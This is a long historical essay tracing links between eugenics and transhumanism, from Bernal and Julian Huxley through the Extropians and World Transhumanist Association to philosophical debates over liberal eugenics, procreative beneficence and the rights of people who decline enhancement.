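Haldane and Muller both wanted to improve people through eggs and sperm. The crystallographer J. D. Bernal, a Marxist, thought that too slow. He wrote in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929) that eugenists might give the world beautiful, healthy and long-lived people but would leave the species as it was.

Bernal imagined rebuilding the body instead. People would spend 60 to 120 years in ordinary bodies, occupied with dancing, poetry and love-making. Surgeons would then move the brain into a short cylinder, keep it supplied with blood, and connect its nerves to artificial senses and limbs. Brains could also link electrically and share their memories. A group of linked minds that kept replacing its dying members would be, barring accidents, immortal. Bernal offered the details as "a fable", but believed in the general scheme and gave it, or something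 like it, "about an even chance" of happening.

Bernal then asked whether everybody would change or only some, and remarked that more fish stayed in the sea than ever came out of it. He thought scientists and people who thought like them, perhaps 10% of the world's population, might separate from the rest. This would spare them the struggle of changing everyone and make the others less hostile. The majority would enjoy peace, plenty, the arts and religion, while scientific rulers used psychology to keep them in "a perfect docility under the appearance of perfect freedom". If the majority ever noticed that something terrifying had happened, it would be too late to stop it.

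Bernal saw two obstacles to such a split. Science depended on other people for technical help and new recruits, and scientists felt loyal to the rest of humanity. He wrote that they would be more shocked than anyone to hear that they were abandoning most of mankind. But he expected both obstacles to weaken. He thought scientists might end up in positions they would never have chosen, because their curiosity "may be stronger than their humanity".

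Bernal then wrote that one could say the scientists would leave humanity behind, or that "the humanity that counts" would change all together and leave behind "those too stupid or too stubborn to change". He added that the world might not have room for both groups. In that case the "better organized beings" would be "obliged in self-defense to reduce the numbers of the others", by means he did not specify, until the others no longer seriously inconvenienced them.

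Bernal thought space might offer a "very convenient solution". The changed people could move there and leave the earth to the old mankind, whom they would regard with "a curious reverence". The earth might become "a human zoo", managed so intelligently that its inhabitants would not know that anyone was observing and experimenting on them.

Strictly read, this is a forecast rather than a recommendation. Bernal wrote that these things might happen, called for no policy, and presented "the humanity that counts" as one of two ways of looking at the split. In another passage, which Dunér quotes, he was kinder to the people who stay, writing that they would develop "a fully-balanced humanity" while the others went "groping unsteadily beyond it".

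But Bernal was not neutral. He called normal man "an evolutionary dead end". He predicted that "very sane reactionaries" would always urge people to remain in their natural state, and that the consequences of what people had already done would carry them along with everyone else. He wrote of "self-defense", although the only harm he mentioned was inconvenience. He said the zoo "should please both sides", even though one side would not know it existed.

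The phrase "too stupid or too stubborn" groups people who could not change with people who would not. Bernal had no category for someone who understood the offer and had good reasons to turn it down. His forecast is similar in form to Galton's of 1873, in which the gifted treat everyone else kindly as long as the others have no children. Bernal's changed humans tolerate the unchanged as long as the unchanged cause no trouble.

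Bernal ended the chapter by asking, without answering, whether people would turn away from a future that offended their earliest desires or whether knowing their new powers would change those desires.

### Julian Huxley before transhumanism

Julian Huxley, a grandson of Darwin's most outspoken defender, T. H. Huxley, tried to put such ideas into practice. In 1929 he and the psychiatrist C. P. Blacker planned a sterilization clinic at a London hospital, but dropped the idea because it might have been illegal. The next year he joined the Eugenics Society's committee for legalizing sterilization.

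Huxley wanted sterilization to be voluntary, but he used the word broadly. In 1931, he and H. G. Wells wrote that some "unteachable" people would need to be sterilized and that no brutality would be necessary. Dunér quotes them as writing that these people could be "bribed or otherwise persuaded to accept voluntary sterilization". Swedish officials later got signatures for sterilization in much the same way. In 1934, Huxley told a public health congress that no responsible person would propose compulsion, and he blamed Germany's new sterilization law on a "different, crazy mentality".

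In *If I Were Dictator*, a partly playful book published that same year, Huxley said that people who believed birth control and related methods were sinful could refuse them but could not spread the belief. He would have any attempt to interfere with other people's liberty in the matter "rigorously suppressed". He also imagined awards for communities with the Best Hundred Babies and the Best Hundred Old Ladies.

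Huxley's views on race changed a good deal, though not completely. He published racist articles in the 1920s. In *We Europeans* (1935), he and the anthropologist A. C. Haddon argued that "race" had no scientific meaning for humans and that people should say "ethnic groups" instead. But Huxley still thought these groups might differ genetically in intelligence and temperament.

His politics had also moved to the left. Huxley told the Eugenics Society in 1936 that a eugenicist who took existing society as given would have to plan for "a capitalist class-system". He preferred to change the society too. He wanted better diets, exercise and equal schooling for everyone. According to Dunér, he wanted them largely because they would make a scientific eugenics possible. Once everyone had grown up in good conditions, the remaining differences would be easier to attribute to heredity. In the same lecture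 Huxley predicted that eugenics would "inevitably become part of the religion of the future".

In 1946, Huxley became the first director-general of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. In a pamphlet setting out a philosophy for the agency, he wrote that the state was not a higher end than the individual, and he stressed human dignity and mutual respect. But as Bashford points out, he also wrote eugenics into the pamphlet and said that humans are not born equal. He accepted that a radical eugenic policy would be politically impossible for many years. In the meantime, he wanted UNESCO to inform the public so that "much that now is unthinkable may at least become thinkable".

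### What Huxley meant by transhumanism

In February 1951, Huxley sketched a new religion for the future and called it transhumanism. He first used the word in public that April, in two lectures in Washington, and it reached a wider audience in 1957 through a short essay of that title. Dunér attributes some scholars' dating of the term to 1927 to a mix-up, since Huxley reissued a 1927 book in the same year as the essay. Before Huxley, the French engineer Jean Coutrot used *transhumanisme* in 1937 to mean a union of different humanisms, and the Canadian writer W. D. Lighthall used the English word in 1940.

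In the 1951 lectures, Huxley described transhumanism as humanity's effort to overcome its limitations and reach "fuller fruition". He used the word more or less interchangeably with "evolutionary humanism", his older name for his outlook. Both rested on his belief that natural selection had almost stopped producing major advances, and that the human species was the only such advance in the last ten million years. He also believed that, through the human mind, evolution had become conscious of itself and could begin to direct itself. He had written in 1942 that further progress hung "on but a single thread", human hereditary material.

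Huxley thought this gave humanity a job to do. In the essay, which opens the collection *New Bottles for New Wine* (1957), he wrote that it was as if man had suddenly been appointed "managing director of the biggest business of all, the business of evolution", without being asked whether he wanted the post, and that "he can't refuse the job".

Huxley had a point about the species as a whole. What people do affects the future of life on earth whether they mean it to or not, so leaving things alone is also a choice. But it doesn't follow that any particular person has to be improved or to want improvement.

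Huxley linked the development of individuals to that of the species. He wanted the human species to transcend itself "in its entirety", not just "an individual here in one way, an individual there in another way". He held that people who developed themselves acted virtuously, because the cosmic process fulfilled itself through them. In 1953 he wrote that grown individuals had duties to society and to themselves, which they met by promoting enhancement. The 1957 essay describes a revolt that would begin by "destroying the ideas and the institutions" that kept people from realizing their possibilities.

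Huxley mostly expected to win over those who would not take part. He hoped the day would come when enough people could truly say "I believe in transhumanism". His essay has nothing like Bernal's zoo, and no changed beings who might find the unchanged a nuisance. But it offers little to a person who hears the case and remains unconvinced. Huxley treated opposition to eugenics as tradition and prejudice, and compared it with earlier opposition to birth control and to the reform of laws on homosexuality. The comparison is poor because those reforms let people make their own choices, whereas Huxley wanted a particular result for the whole species.

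But he wanted people he considered genetically "inferior" or "defective" to have fewer children or none. Dunér finds that he recommended this both in the UNESCO pamphlet and in the 1960s. So although he wanted transhumanism to be for all of humanity, he thought some people could contribute best by having no descendants.

Aldous had seen a danger in this before his brother Julian began using the word "transhumanism". In November 1942 he wrote to Julian that any religion occupied with a better future risked becoming ruthless, because people will behave terribly for the sake of a distant goal. He recommended mysticism, which is concerned with an eternal present.

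Scholars disagree about how far Huxley wanted people to change. He wrote of "man remaining man, but transcending himself", and Zakariya takes this to mean that he wanted to develop a fixed store of human potential, not to produce posthumans, a word Huxley never used. Dunér thinks Huxley went further. In the same essay, Huxley looked forward to an existence as different from ours as ours is from that of Peking man, an extinct form of human, and he later wrote of "the eugenic transformation of man's genetic nature".

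### President of the Eugenics Society

Huxley was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. By then fewer scientists agreed with him. In his 1959 Reith Lectures for the BBC, the zoologist Peter Medawar urged eugenicists to rethink, because human genetics had turned out to be much more complicated than anyone had supposed. "Twenty years ago it all seemed easy," he said. Geneticists were also finding far more genetic variation in natural populations than they had expected. If that variation was useful, it was hard to say what a breeding programme should aim for.

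On June 6, 1962, Huxley gave the society's Galton Lecture, *Eugenics in Evolutionary Perspective*. By then he had adopted something close to Muller's plan. In lectures and essays from these years, he recommended artificial insemination with the deep-frozen sperm of "outstanding male donors", and he foresaw the transfer of eggs from "admired female donors". The new contraceptive pill would help separate sex from reproduction. He hoped to raise intelligence, imagination and the ability to cooperate.

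In some ways this was a gentler eugenics than his programme of the 1930s. That month he told *New Scientist* that nobody could improve humankind by "stock breeding", but that improvement could come by consent, through persuasion, education and good leadership. He wanted to preserve variety, and suggested the motto "Free but Unequal". Critics of the lecture still called him cold-blooded. The year before, the theologian Ian Ramsey had accused him of holding a disastrous and tyrannical idea of humankind.

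C. S. Lewis had made a more searching objection in the 1940s. He imagined eugenics and psychology one day giving Man full control over himself, and asked of that victory, "who, precisely, will have won it?" Huxley often wrote of what "man" or "humanity" would decide. But someone would have to choose the outstanding donors, and the people Huxley wanted to discourage from having children would probably have no say in the choice.

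### Three historians on Huxley

Historians agree that Huxley remained a eugenicist after the war, but they disagree about why and about how much of transhumanism his eugenics accounts for.

In *Julian Huxley and the Continuity of Eugenics in Twentieth-century Britain* (2012), Paul Weindling argues that eugenics in Britain survived the defeat of Nazism and that Huxley helped to carry it into the debates of the post-war decades. The dates support this view. Huxley became president of the Eugenics Society eight years after he coined "transhumanism", so he can hardly have meant the word as a break with eugenics. The historian Riskin (2026), in *Eugenics and the Modern Synthesis, Part II*, likewise writes that Huxley "personifies the conjunction" of eugenics with genetics and modern evolutionary theory.

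Bashford is more interested in how Huxley could promote UNESCO's statements against racism and also lead the Eugenics Society, a combination that seems strange now. She writes that Huxley thought the Nazis had produced a dangerous and racist version of eugenics, and that eugenics "needed rescuing, not abandoning". She adds that British eugenicists were more concerned with mental illness and fitness than with race. She tries to judge the Huxleys by the standards of their time without excusing their bigotry. Her account explains how Huxley could sincerely oppose racism and support eugenics, but it is less reassuring about psychiatric patients, since British eugenicists worried about them most.

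Dunér sees eugenics as part of a larger wish to control chance, including the chances of heredity and death. She thinks transhumanism grew out of Huxley's story of evolutionary progress, the experimental biology of the 1920s, and a spiritual crisis about the place of human beings in a universe without a plan, and she finds this wish in all three. The historian Marianne Sommer has argued that for Huxley eugenics "mostly receded into the future" once he had accepted the new genetics. Dunér replies that this underrates both his eugenic work and his taste for rule by experts. Sommer comes close to Dunér's view in *Scientific Humanisms and the Anthropocene*, where she places Huxley's humanism among "utopias of global scientific planning".

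Dunér also describes a real change after 1945, when Huxley began to put the individual ahead of the state and to write less about social planning. Weindling's emphasis on continuity can obscure this change. It matters for people who decline enhancement, because someone who may be persuaded but not compelled is much better off than someone facing a real or imagined dictator.

Huxley clearly connects eugenics to transhumanism, since he popularized the word "transhumanism" and was also a leading eugenicist. Whether later transhumanists took their ideas from him is a separate question, and they seldom discuss him at length. His transhumanism kept the eugenic premise that some people's children raise the quality of the species and other people's lower it, which is the part of his thinking Galton would have recognized most easily.

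## 1945 to 2005: Eugenics loses its name and transhumanism becomes a movement

In 1960, while Huxley was its president, the British Eugenics Society resolved to follow a policy of "crypto-eugenics". The psychiatrist C. P. Blacker, who had once planned a sterilization clinic with Huxley, had described this as pursuing eugenic ends by less obvious means. In practice, it meant giving more money to birth control organisations and talking less about eugenics.

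Frederick Osborn, the leading figure in the American Eugenics Society, told a London audience in 1956 that eugenicists should stop telling people their genes were inferior, because nobody would ever agree. He recommended "voluntary unconscious selection" instead. He thought that if society encouraged births in affectionate and responsible homes, the right couples would have more children without anyone mentioning heredity. This approach was far gentler than a court order, but people who didn't know about it could not decline it.

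### The aim after 1945

Several eugenic institutions changed their names, for different reasons. Osborn thought eugenics would do better under another name. The geneticist Lionel Penrose, who held the Galton chair of eugenics at University College London, thought poorly of eugenics itself. In 1954 he renamed the journal he edited from *Annals of Eugenics* to *Annals of Human Genetics*, and he later had the title of his chair changed too. The British eugenics society kept its name until 1989, when it became the Galton Institute.

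The geneticist Sheldon Reed coined the term "genetic counseling" in 1947. During the 1950s, as Dunér recounts, counsellors came to accept that they should serve the client rather than the population. A counsellor would tell a couple the chance that their next child would have a disorder, then leave the decision to them. Many pioneers of human genetics were eugenicists, and some expected well-informed couples to choose as a eugenicist would wish, but couples who chose otherwise were free to have the child. Prenatal testing then gave many more people a test they could accept or refuse. American doctors made about 5,000 prenatal diagnoses of genetic disorders in total before 1976, and at least 20,000 a year soon afterwards.

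Some governments went on using force, though usually to reduce births. Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency in India in June 1975, and her son Sanjay campaigned for sterilization. Officials had quotas, and teachers could lose pay if they brought in too few people. In Delhi, a sterilization certificate helped families get a plot of land after the authorities had demolished their homes. Surgeons sterilized about 8 million people, most of them men, in the year to March 1977, roughly three times as many as the year before. An official inquiry later recorded 1,774 deaths linked to the operations. Voters removed the government in March 1977.

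The Indian planners wanted fewer people and did not claim to be breeding better ones, so their programme was not eugenics in Galton's sense. But its effects were similar, because the poor had the least power to refuse.

Singapore's prime minister, Lee Kuan Yew, wanted to change who had children. In August 1983 he warned that women with degrees were having too few, and he attributed about 80% of a person's performance to heredity. The next year his government gave priority in school admission to the children of graduate mothers who had three or more. It also offered 10,000 Singapore dollars to poor women with little schooling if they agreed to sterilization after their first or second child. The government was practising both positive and negative eugenics, without compelling anyone. But a poor woman who refused sterilization turned down more than many families earned in a year, while a graduate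 who stayed single lost nothing she already had. The scheme was very unpopular, including among graduates. The ruling party's vote share fell by nearly 13 percentage points in the December 1984 election, and the government dropped the school priority in 1985.

Robert Graham, a California businessman who had made his money from shatterproof spectacle lenses, put Hermann Muller's plan into practice. The two men discussed a sperm bank in the 1960s but fell out, partly because Muller cared about cooperativeness as well as intelligence. Graham opened the Repository for Germinal Choice around 1980, more than a decade after Muller's death, and advertised sperm from Nobel laureates. Only one laureate, the physicist William Shockley, publicly admitted to donating, and no laureate's sperm produced a child. Other donors fathered a little over 200 children before the bank closed in 1999. Women used the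 bank by choice, and people who didn't use it faced no penalty. Graham was still a eugenicist, because he founded the bank in the belief that less intelligent people were having too many children.

### From FM-2030 to the World Transhumanist Association

Eugenicists thought some people had bad heredity, whereas the people who began calling themselves transhuman in these years thought everyone did. Robert Ettinger, who had launched the idea of freezing the dead for later revival, wrote in 1978 that to be born human "is an affliction". The Iranian-American writer Fereidoun Esfandiary, who later changed his name to FM-2030, called biology the "primary perpetrator of inequality" and asked how free he could be in a body he had never chosen.

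On this view nobody starts out as one of the fit, which removes the old ranking by class and race. But it may be no kinder to people who decline enhancement, because if being human is an affliction, a person content to stay human must be making a mistake. Ettinger thought so, writing that "human stupidity is formidable, but not invincible", and that sooner or later most people would want immortality.

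FM-2030 taught in New York from 1965. His book *Are You a Transhuman?* (1989) listed signs that a person was becoming posthuman, including prostheses, plastic surgery, constant travel, a lack of religious belief and a rejection of traditional family values. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom (2005) remarks that nobody satisfactorily explained why a nose job and frequent air travel would bring someone closer to posthumanity.

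The movement began to organize in California. Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. They coined the word "extropy" as an opposite of entropy, and their followers called themselves Extropians. The institute's email list drew in people interested in cryonics, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence and life extension, who had until then belonged to separate groups. Extropians were at first strongly libertarian and opposed central planning. They also saw that their aims might raise suspicion. According to Dunér, the magazine advertised a recorded lecture in which More asked how humankind could change its nature "without the oppression of central control and social engineering".

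The psychologist Timothy Leary, an early enthusiast whom the Extropians admired, had arranged to have his body frozen but changed his mind shortly before he died in 1996. In *Extropy*, More called it a "disappointing death" and could find only one explanation, the "sheer foolishness" of believing in reincarnation. The Extropians respected Leary's right to refuse, since nobody tried to stop him, but they had much less respect for his reasons.

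In early 1998 Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. They wanted an organisation for transhumanists of every political view, and one that academics could take seriously. Bostrom writes that some critics had found the earlier groups cultish. By 2005 the association had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries. Its two founding texts were the Transhumanist Declaration and the Transhumanist FAQ. Bostrom produced the FAQ, and more than fifty people commented on drafts. The contributors included Kathryn Aegis, a feminist and disability rights activist.

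The 1998 Declaration claims a moral right to use technology to extend one's capacities "for those who so wish". This implies a right to refuse, which the FAQ states explicitly in its passage about people who choose to remain unenhanced. The 2003 version of the FAQ also describes the old programmes of forced sterilization and selective breeding as "entirely contrary to the tolerant humanistic and scientific tenets of transhumanism". It condemns their coercion and their assumptions about race and class. It also makes a practical objection, much like one Muller and Bernal had made earlier, that selective breeding would have been too slow to work.

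The Center for Genetics and Society (CGS), an American group critical of such technologies, reported in *Advocates for transhuman* that transhumanists disagreed about the word "eugenics". Some defined eugenics as authoritarian and so rejected it, while others wanted to reclaim the word and considered the Nazi programme a perversion of a commendable practice. According to CGS, most transhumanists rejected explicitly racist eugenics.

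### The freedom to change and the freedom not to

More coined the term "morphological freedom" for the freedom to alter one's body at will. The fullest argument for it came from Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscientist and a regular on the Extropians' list, in a talk in Berlin in June 2001. In *Morphological Freedom*, Sandberg (2013) derives the right from other rights. He argues that people have a right to live and to seek happiness. They can do neither unless they are free to act, and they are not free if somebody else controls their bodies, so they have a right to their own bodies. If their happiness requires changing their bodies, whether by dyeing their hair or changing sex, they have a right to do so.

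Sandberg treats this as a negative right, meaning other people must not interfere but need not help. If he wants green skin, others may not stop him, but they don't have to pay for it. The same right protects a person who wants no change, since "nobody may force us to change in a way we do not desire".

Sandberg thinks protection against force is perhaps the most compelling reason to accept the right. He gives the example of a country with public health care where doctors can restore function to many disabled people. A cost-conscious official will be tempted to make them all accept treatment. Many will want it, but others have built their lives and identities around their disability and may experience an imposed cure as an attack on their dignity.

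Sandberg argues that a ban on forced treatment would not be enough, because an official could still call people who refuse irresponsible and accuse them of wasting public money, so he also wants laws against discrimination and a public ethic of tolerance. These protections go much further than what Galton offered the few who might "refuse obedience", and they address the kind of pressure that Galton, Huxley and the Swedish authorities all thought acceptable.

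Sandberg also has a political argument for joining the two freedoms. He argues that laws based on fear of a new technology will lose support as people get used to it. A right that also lets people use the technology will keep its supporters, who will have a reason to defend those who refuse. At least one listener, Williams (2001), singled out the idea of a "right to remain handicapped" for praise in *Re: Morphological Freedom*, a message to the Extropians' list.

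The argument has two large gaps. Sandberg limits it to informed, consenting adults and sets aside mentally ill people and "pre-persons" such as embryos as hard cases. He reasonably says that every ethical system has hard cases, but eugenic laws were aimed mostly at people whom officials judged unable to consent, and at children not yet born, so the right is least clear for the main targets of those laws. Transhumanists usually gave the decision about future children to the parents, which leaves the child no say. Bostrom's article *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* lists two separate freedoms: individuals should have broad discretion over their own bodies, and parents should normally decide which reproductive technologies to use.

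The other gap is that a negative right does not help people who want an enhancement but cannot afford it. Sandberg replies that the cost of technology falls quickly, and that new technologies now spread in much less than a human generation. That may be true of telephones, but expensive medical care has often stayed expensive.

### Four forecasts about people who stay as they are

While transhumanist organisations were promising to respect people's choice to refuse enhancement, some well-known technologists were predicting that those who refused would be worse off. Such a forecast can be a plain prediction, a warning or an expression of approval, and it is often more than one of these.

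The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in *Mind Children* (1988) that robots would displace everyone, whether or not they accepted enhancement, and that the human race would be "swept away by the tide of cultural change". In *Robot* (1999) he predicted that biological people would first live on Earth in leisure, supported by taxes on automated companies. Anyone who wanted to enhance themselves beyond a legal limit would have to give up their standing as a human and move into space. Moravec divides the species as Bernal did, but has the unenhanced make the rules, at least for a while. In the long run he expected machine minds to spread and absorb the Earth too.

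Moravec also approved. He thought of intelligent machines as humanity's children and wanted people to make way for them gladly. He told the critic Mark Dery in the 1990s that what people did hardly mattered, because they would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". He did not regard the end of humanity as a disaster, though he had no plan to harm anyone.

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil called unenhanced people MOSHs, for "Mostly Original Substrate Humans". In his forecast for 2099, people without neural implants cannot take a meaningful part in conversations with people who have them, though the law protects their rights. Kurzweil welcomed this future as a whole, and one of his characters cheerfully calls him a MOSH. He did not propose forcing anyone to accept enhancement or wish the unenhanced ill, and he gave no sign that he meant the passage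 as a warning. But it is hard to see how people who cannot follow their society's discussions would defend their rights if anyone challenged them.

Kevin Warwick, a British engineer who had electronic devices implanted in his own arm, was harsher. In an interview with the French newspaper *Libération* in the early 2000s, he said that people who decided to stay human and refused to improve themselves would have a serious handicap. He said they would form a subspecies, "the chimpanzees of the future". The remark is phrased as a prediction, and he probably meant it partly as a warning, since he also believed that machines might come to dominate humans and that people could keep up by merging with them. But he had already chosen enhancement for himself, and a listener could easily take the remark as contempt. It was aimed directly at those who decline, unlike Bernal's phrase about people "too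 stupid or too stubborn to change".

In *The Artilect War* (2005), the Australian computer scientist Hugo de Garis predicted a war over whether to build machines vastly more intelligent than humans. "Cosmists" would want to build them, "Terrans" would want to prevent it, and the fighting could kill billions. The Terrans want to stop everyone, not just decline the technology for themselves, because a machine that could exterminate humanity would threaten people who had never asked for it. De Garis thought their fear reasonable, which makes him fairer to opponents than the other three were. He meant the book as a warning and said he feared for his grandchildren's generation, but on balance he counted himself a Cosmist and continued his research.

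None of these men wanted to stop anyone from having children, and none spoke for the World Transhumanist Association, but Moravec and Kurzweil were among the writers its members took most seriously. The FAQ's promise to respect a person's choice to stay unenhanced does not really address what these men wrote, because other people can respect that choice and still leave the person unable to get a job or follow an argument.

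### Did the founders inherit transhumanism or find it later?

More has claimed that the modern movement coined "transhumanism" independently, and that Huxley's use of the word came to light only years later. The artist Natasha Vita-More, another early leader, calls the supposed connection with Huxley a "misconception". Dunér checked what the founders had been reading, and her evidence suggests that the history is more complicated than these accounts.

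FM-2030's teaching papers show he used *The Prometheus Project* by the physicist Gerald Feinberg, *Future Shock* by Alvin Toffler and *Cyborg* by D. S. Halacy. Feinberg and Toffler both drew on Huxley, and Halacy recommended Huxley's idea of the transhuman as a name for the improved human he was describing. Ettinger used "transhumanity" in 1972, when the word was already in fairly wide use, and later said he could not remember where he had first met it. The psychologist Abraham Maslow, whom FM-2030 also read, had recommended "trans-humanistic" to a colleague in 1967 and named Huxley as its source.

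More published a list of recommended books in *Extropy* in 1990. One, by the science journalist Albert Rosenfeld, mentions "Sir Julian Huxley's 'trans-humans'", and another, by the physicist Freeman Dyson, acknowledges a debt to Haldane and Bernal. In 1991 the magazine printed a glossary that credited "transhuman" to Huxley and "transhumanism" to More, which is nearly backwards. A similar list in 1993 left Huxley out. So the Extropians knew of Huxley by 1991, but that does not show that More had read him before writing his 1990 essay on transhumanism.

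Dunér considers two reasons for the silence. One is that Huxley's eugenics was embarrassing, and the other is that people who think of themselves as belonging to the future have little interest in citing the past. The second seems at least as likely, since Ettinger was just as dismissive of H. G. Wells.

The evidence for Muller is weaker. Popular books on genetics discussed his plan in the 1960s, so the founders may well have come across it, but Graham is the one who clearly acted on it.

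By 2005 transhumanists wanted their movement to have a respectable past. Bostrom traces its history from the Epic of Gilgamesh through the Renaissance and the Enlightenment to Haldane, Bernal and Huxley. He describes the eugenic programmes frankly and says that almost everyone now condemns them. But he introduces Huxley as a distinguished biologist, UNESCO's first director-general and a founder of the World Wildlife Fund, without mentioning that Huxley was president of the Eugenics Society. He mentions Bernal's writing on space colonies and bionic implants but not his human zoo. A reader would think that eugenics and the ancestors of transhumanism were separate subjects.

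Other scholars have found transhumanists' accounts of their intellectual ancestry unreliable in general. The sociologist James Michael MacFarlane notes that transhumanists use such histories strategically. *Bioethics and Transhumanism* (Porter 2017) describes Susan Levin's similar criticism that when transhumanists claim Plato, Aristotle and Prometheus, they take ancient ideas out of context to make their own look familiar. If transhumanists chose ancestors partly to reassure people, their naming Huxley in 2005 is weak evidence that he influenced them. Their denials are not strong evidence that he didn't. The historian Elise Bohan also rejects the link to Huxley, but Dunér points out that she relies on the statements of More and Vita-More.

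Huxley's word "transhumanism" and his story of a species taking charge of its own evolution probably reached the movement's founders second-hand, through popular books about the future. Dunér thinks the broader trend would probably have followed the same course even if he had never used the word. There is no sign that the eugenics societies founded, funded or staffed the transhumanist ones. Bashford sees more continuity than Dunér does, and thinks the only real difference between Huxley's project and the later one is the new importance of the individual.

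Some transhumanists have said which part of eugenics they kept. *neugenic nation* (2007), a post on the transhumanist blog Sentient Developments, separates the idea that people can and should improve human heredity from the idea that the state or another powerful group should enforce the improvement. According to the post, transhumanists tend to accept the first idea and reject the second.

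## 1996 to 2020: Philosophers debate whether anyone may refuse and what the unenhanced are owed

Like the transhumanists, Nicholas Agar, a philosopher in New Zealand, wanted to improve heredity without involving the state. He defended this view in 1998 under the name "liberal eugenics", and later wrote a book with that title. He argued that governments should stay neutral about what makes a good life and let parents choose their children's traits by their own values. Parents already use diet, tutors and good schools to make their children healthier and cleverer, and Agar saw no reason to forbid them from pursuing the same aims genetically. But he thought parents should not choose traits that would leave a child with fewer choices about how to live.

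In *From Chance to Choice* (2000), the American philosophers Allen Buchanan, Dan Brock, Norman Daniels and Daniel Wikler thought the deepest fault of the old eugenics was unfairness, though force and bad science were also faults. Eugenicists promised benefits to society as a whole, while poor and disabled people bore the burdens and got little in return. The four thought new genetic techniques could avoid this fault if people shared the benefits and burdens fairly. They relied less on parents than Agar did, and thought justice might require the state to provide some genetic treatments.

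The American philosopher Michael Sandel argued that liberal eugenics may not leave parents as free to decline as it seems to. States make schooling compulsory, so if changing a child's genes is just another way of educating the child, as its defenders claim, a liberal government could apparently require that too.

### Children, blame and disability

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas was more worried about the child. A teenager whose parents pushed her into piano lessons can argue with them and eventually give up the piano, but she cannot give up a gene they chose for her. Habermas thought that people who knew their parents had designed them might not see their lives as their own, or see themselves as their parents' equals. Defenders of liberal eugenics reply that children don't choose the genes they get by chance either, and that nobody can undo a bad early childhood. That is a fair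 reply about how much control the child has, but being subject to another person's plan is still different from having bad luck.

Sandel's best-known objection is that enhancement would make people forget their talents are largely a gift. His remarks about blame are more important for people who decline. He observed that many parents of children with Down's syndrome already feel judged for not having prevented the birth. People can be held responsible for more things as they gain more choices. He imagined a basketball coach who now blames a player for standing in the wrong place and may one day blame him for being too short. Sandel also thought people share the costs of illness partly because nobody knows who will fall ill, and that they might be less willing to share them once bad genes seemed like someone's choice.

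Disability scholars objected to the idea of improvement itself. Adrienne Asch, a bioethicist who was blind, argued that parents who reject a future child because of one trait let that trait stand for the whole person. The usual reply is that people can try to prevent a condition without thinking less of those who have it, as women do when they take folic acid to prevent spina bifida. But taking folic acid doesn't involve choosing one possible child over another, so the comparison only partly answers her objection.

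Dede (2021), in *Inequality and Discrimination in Biomedical Enhancement*, argues that advocates of enhancement understand autonomy too narrowly, as control over oneself and one's surroundings. By that standard, a life of depending on other people looks worse regardless of how it is going. Giving everyone free access to enhancement would not fix this. Dede concludes that enhancement is inherently incompatible with justice for disabled people. That seems too strong, since a deaf person might well want a better memory. But the criticism does apply to anyone who assumes that refusing an extra ability must be a mistake.

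### Procreative beneficence

Agar argued that parents may select their children's traits. In 2001 the Australian philosopher Julian Savulescu argued that they should, and called his principle "procreative beneficence". His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Parents who use IVF and genetic tests can choose among several possible children.
2. Some genes, including genes that have nothing to do with disease, affect how well a life is likely to go.
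3. If one option is likely to turn out better than another, and nothing else counts against it, there is good reason to choose it.
4. So parents should select the child, of those they could have, whose life they expect to go best.

Savulescu began with a couple who have two healthy embryos, one with a genetic tendency to asthma. Most people would implant the one without it. He then applied the same reasoning to intelligence, and said parents should be allowed to select for such traits in some cases, even if this increased social inequality.

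A couple who choose an embryo with a tendency to asthma over one without it don't harm or wrong the resulting child, because the other embryo would have become somebody else. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, thinks there can still be a strong reason, which he calls "impersonal", to make sure that a better life is lived rather than a worse one, whoever lives it. Eugenicists also cared about the quality of future lives without having any particular person in mind, although they usually valued those lives for what they would do for the nation.

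Savulescu thought doctors could try to persuade a couple who were making the wrong choice, but should then respect their decision. In 2002, the *Washington Post* reported that Sharon Duchesneau and Candy McCullough, a deaf couple in Maryland, had used a sperm donor with a long family history of deafness because they hoped for a deaf child. They considered deafness a culture, not a disability. Savulescu thought deafness was a disadvantage and that selecting for it was a mistake, but he defended their freedom to do it. He argued that people can only find out which lives are good if couples may act on their own judgement.

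How wrong it is for a couple to decline depends on how strong the principle is. Sparrow (2007), in *Procreative Beneficence, Obligation, and Eugenics*, accuses Savulescu of confusing reasons with obligations. A father may have a good reason to move to a town with better schools and still do nothing wrong by staying. Sparrow adds that even the best parents don't do everything they think would be best for their children. Savulescu and Kahane (2009), in *The moral obligation to create children with the best chance*, restated the principle as a "significant moral reason" for couples who decide to have a child, though they kept the word "obligation" in their title.

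The principle also implies that nearly all parents fall short, unless the cost and discomfort of IVF excuse them, because couples who conceive through sex pass up the chance to choose among embryos. Cherry and Fan (2026) note in *Human Enhancement, Bioethics, and Moral Diversity* that other supporters of enhancement argue it may be a duty for a different reason, which is that it could make up for nature's unequal distribution of talent.

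### Does maximizing lead back to the old eugenics?

Robert Sparrow made a more serious charge in a 2011 article, *A Not-So-New Eugenics*. He criticized Savulescu and the British philosopher John Harris, who also thinks parents have a duty to enhance their children. Sparrow argued that their reasoning would produce a world not very different from the one eugenicists wanted a century earlier.

How well a life goes depends partly on the society around it. In a racist society, a child of the favoured race can expect an easier life, so parents who must choose the child with the best expected life seem to have a reason to choose that race. The same reasoning applies to sex and height. Parents who apply this principle in the same society will also tend to want the same kind of child. This undermines the claim that the new eugenics is pluralist, because parents would be free to choose but the principle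 would count only a few choices as right.

Sparrow also doubted that people who judge actions by their results can rule out force. If it matters so much that children have the best possible lives, the government appears to have a reason to use any subsidy or penalty that would lead more parents to select well. Muller had expected women to be proud to bear the child of an outstanding man. Someone who believes parents should have the best child possible might tell women they ought to bear such a child, unless that principle covers only a couple's own eggs and sperm.

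The best reply is that procreative beneficence is only one moral reason among several. Parents also have reason not to go along with racism, and reproductive freedom is valuable in itself. Savulescu and Kahane are also concerned with how the child's life goes, whereas Galton cared much more about breeding a better population than about any particular child.

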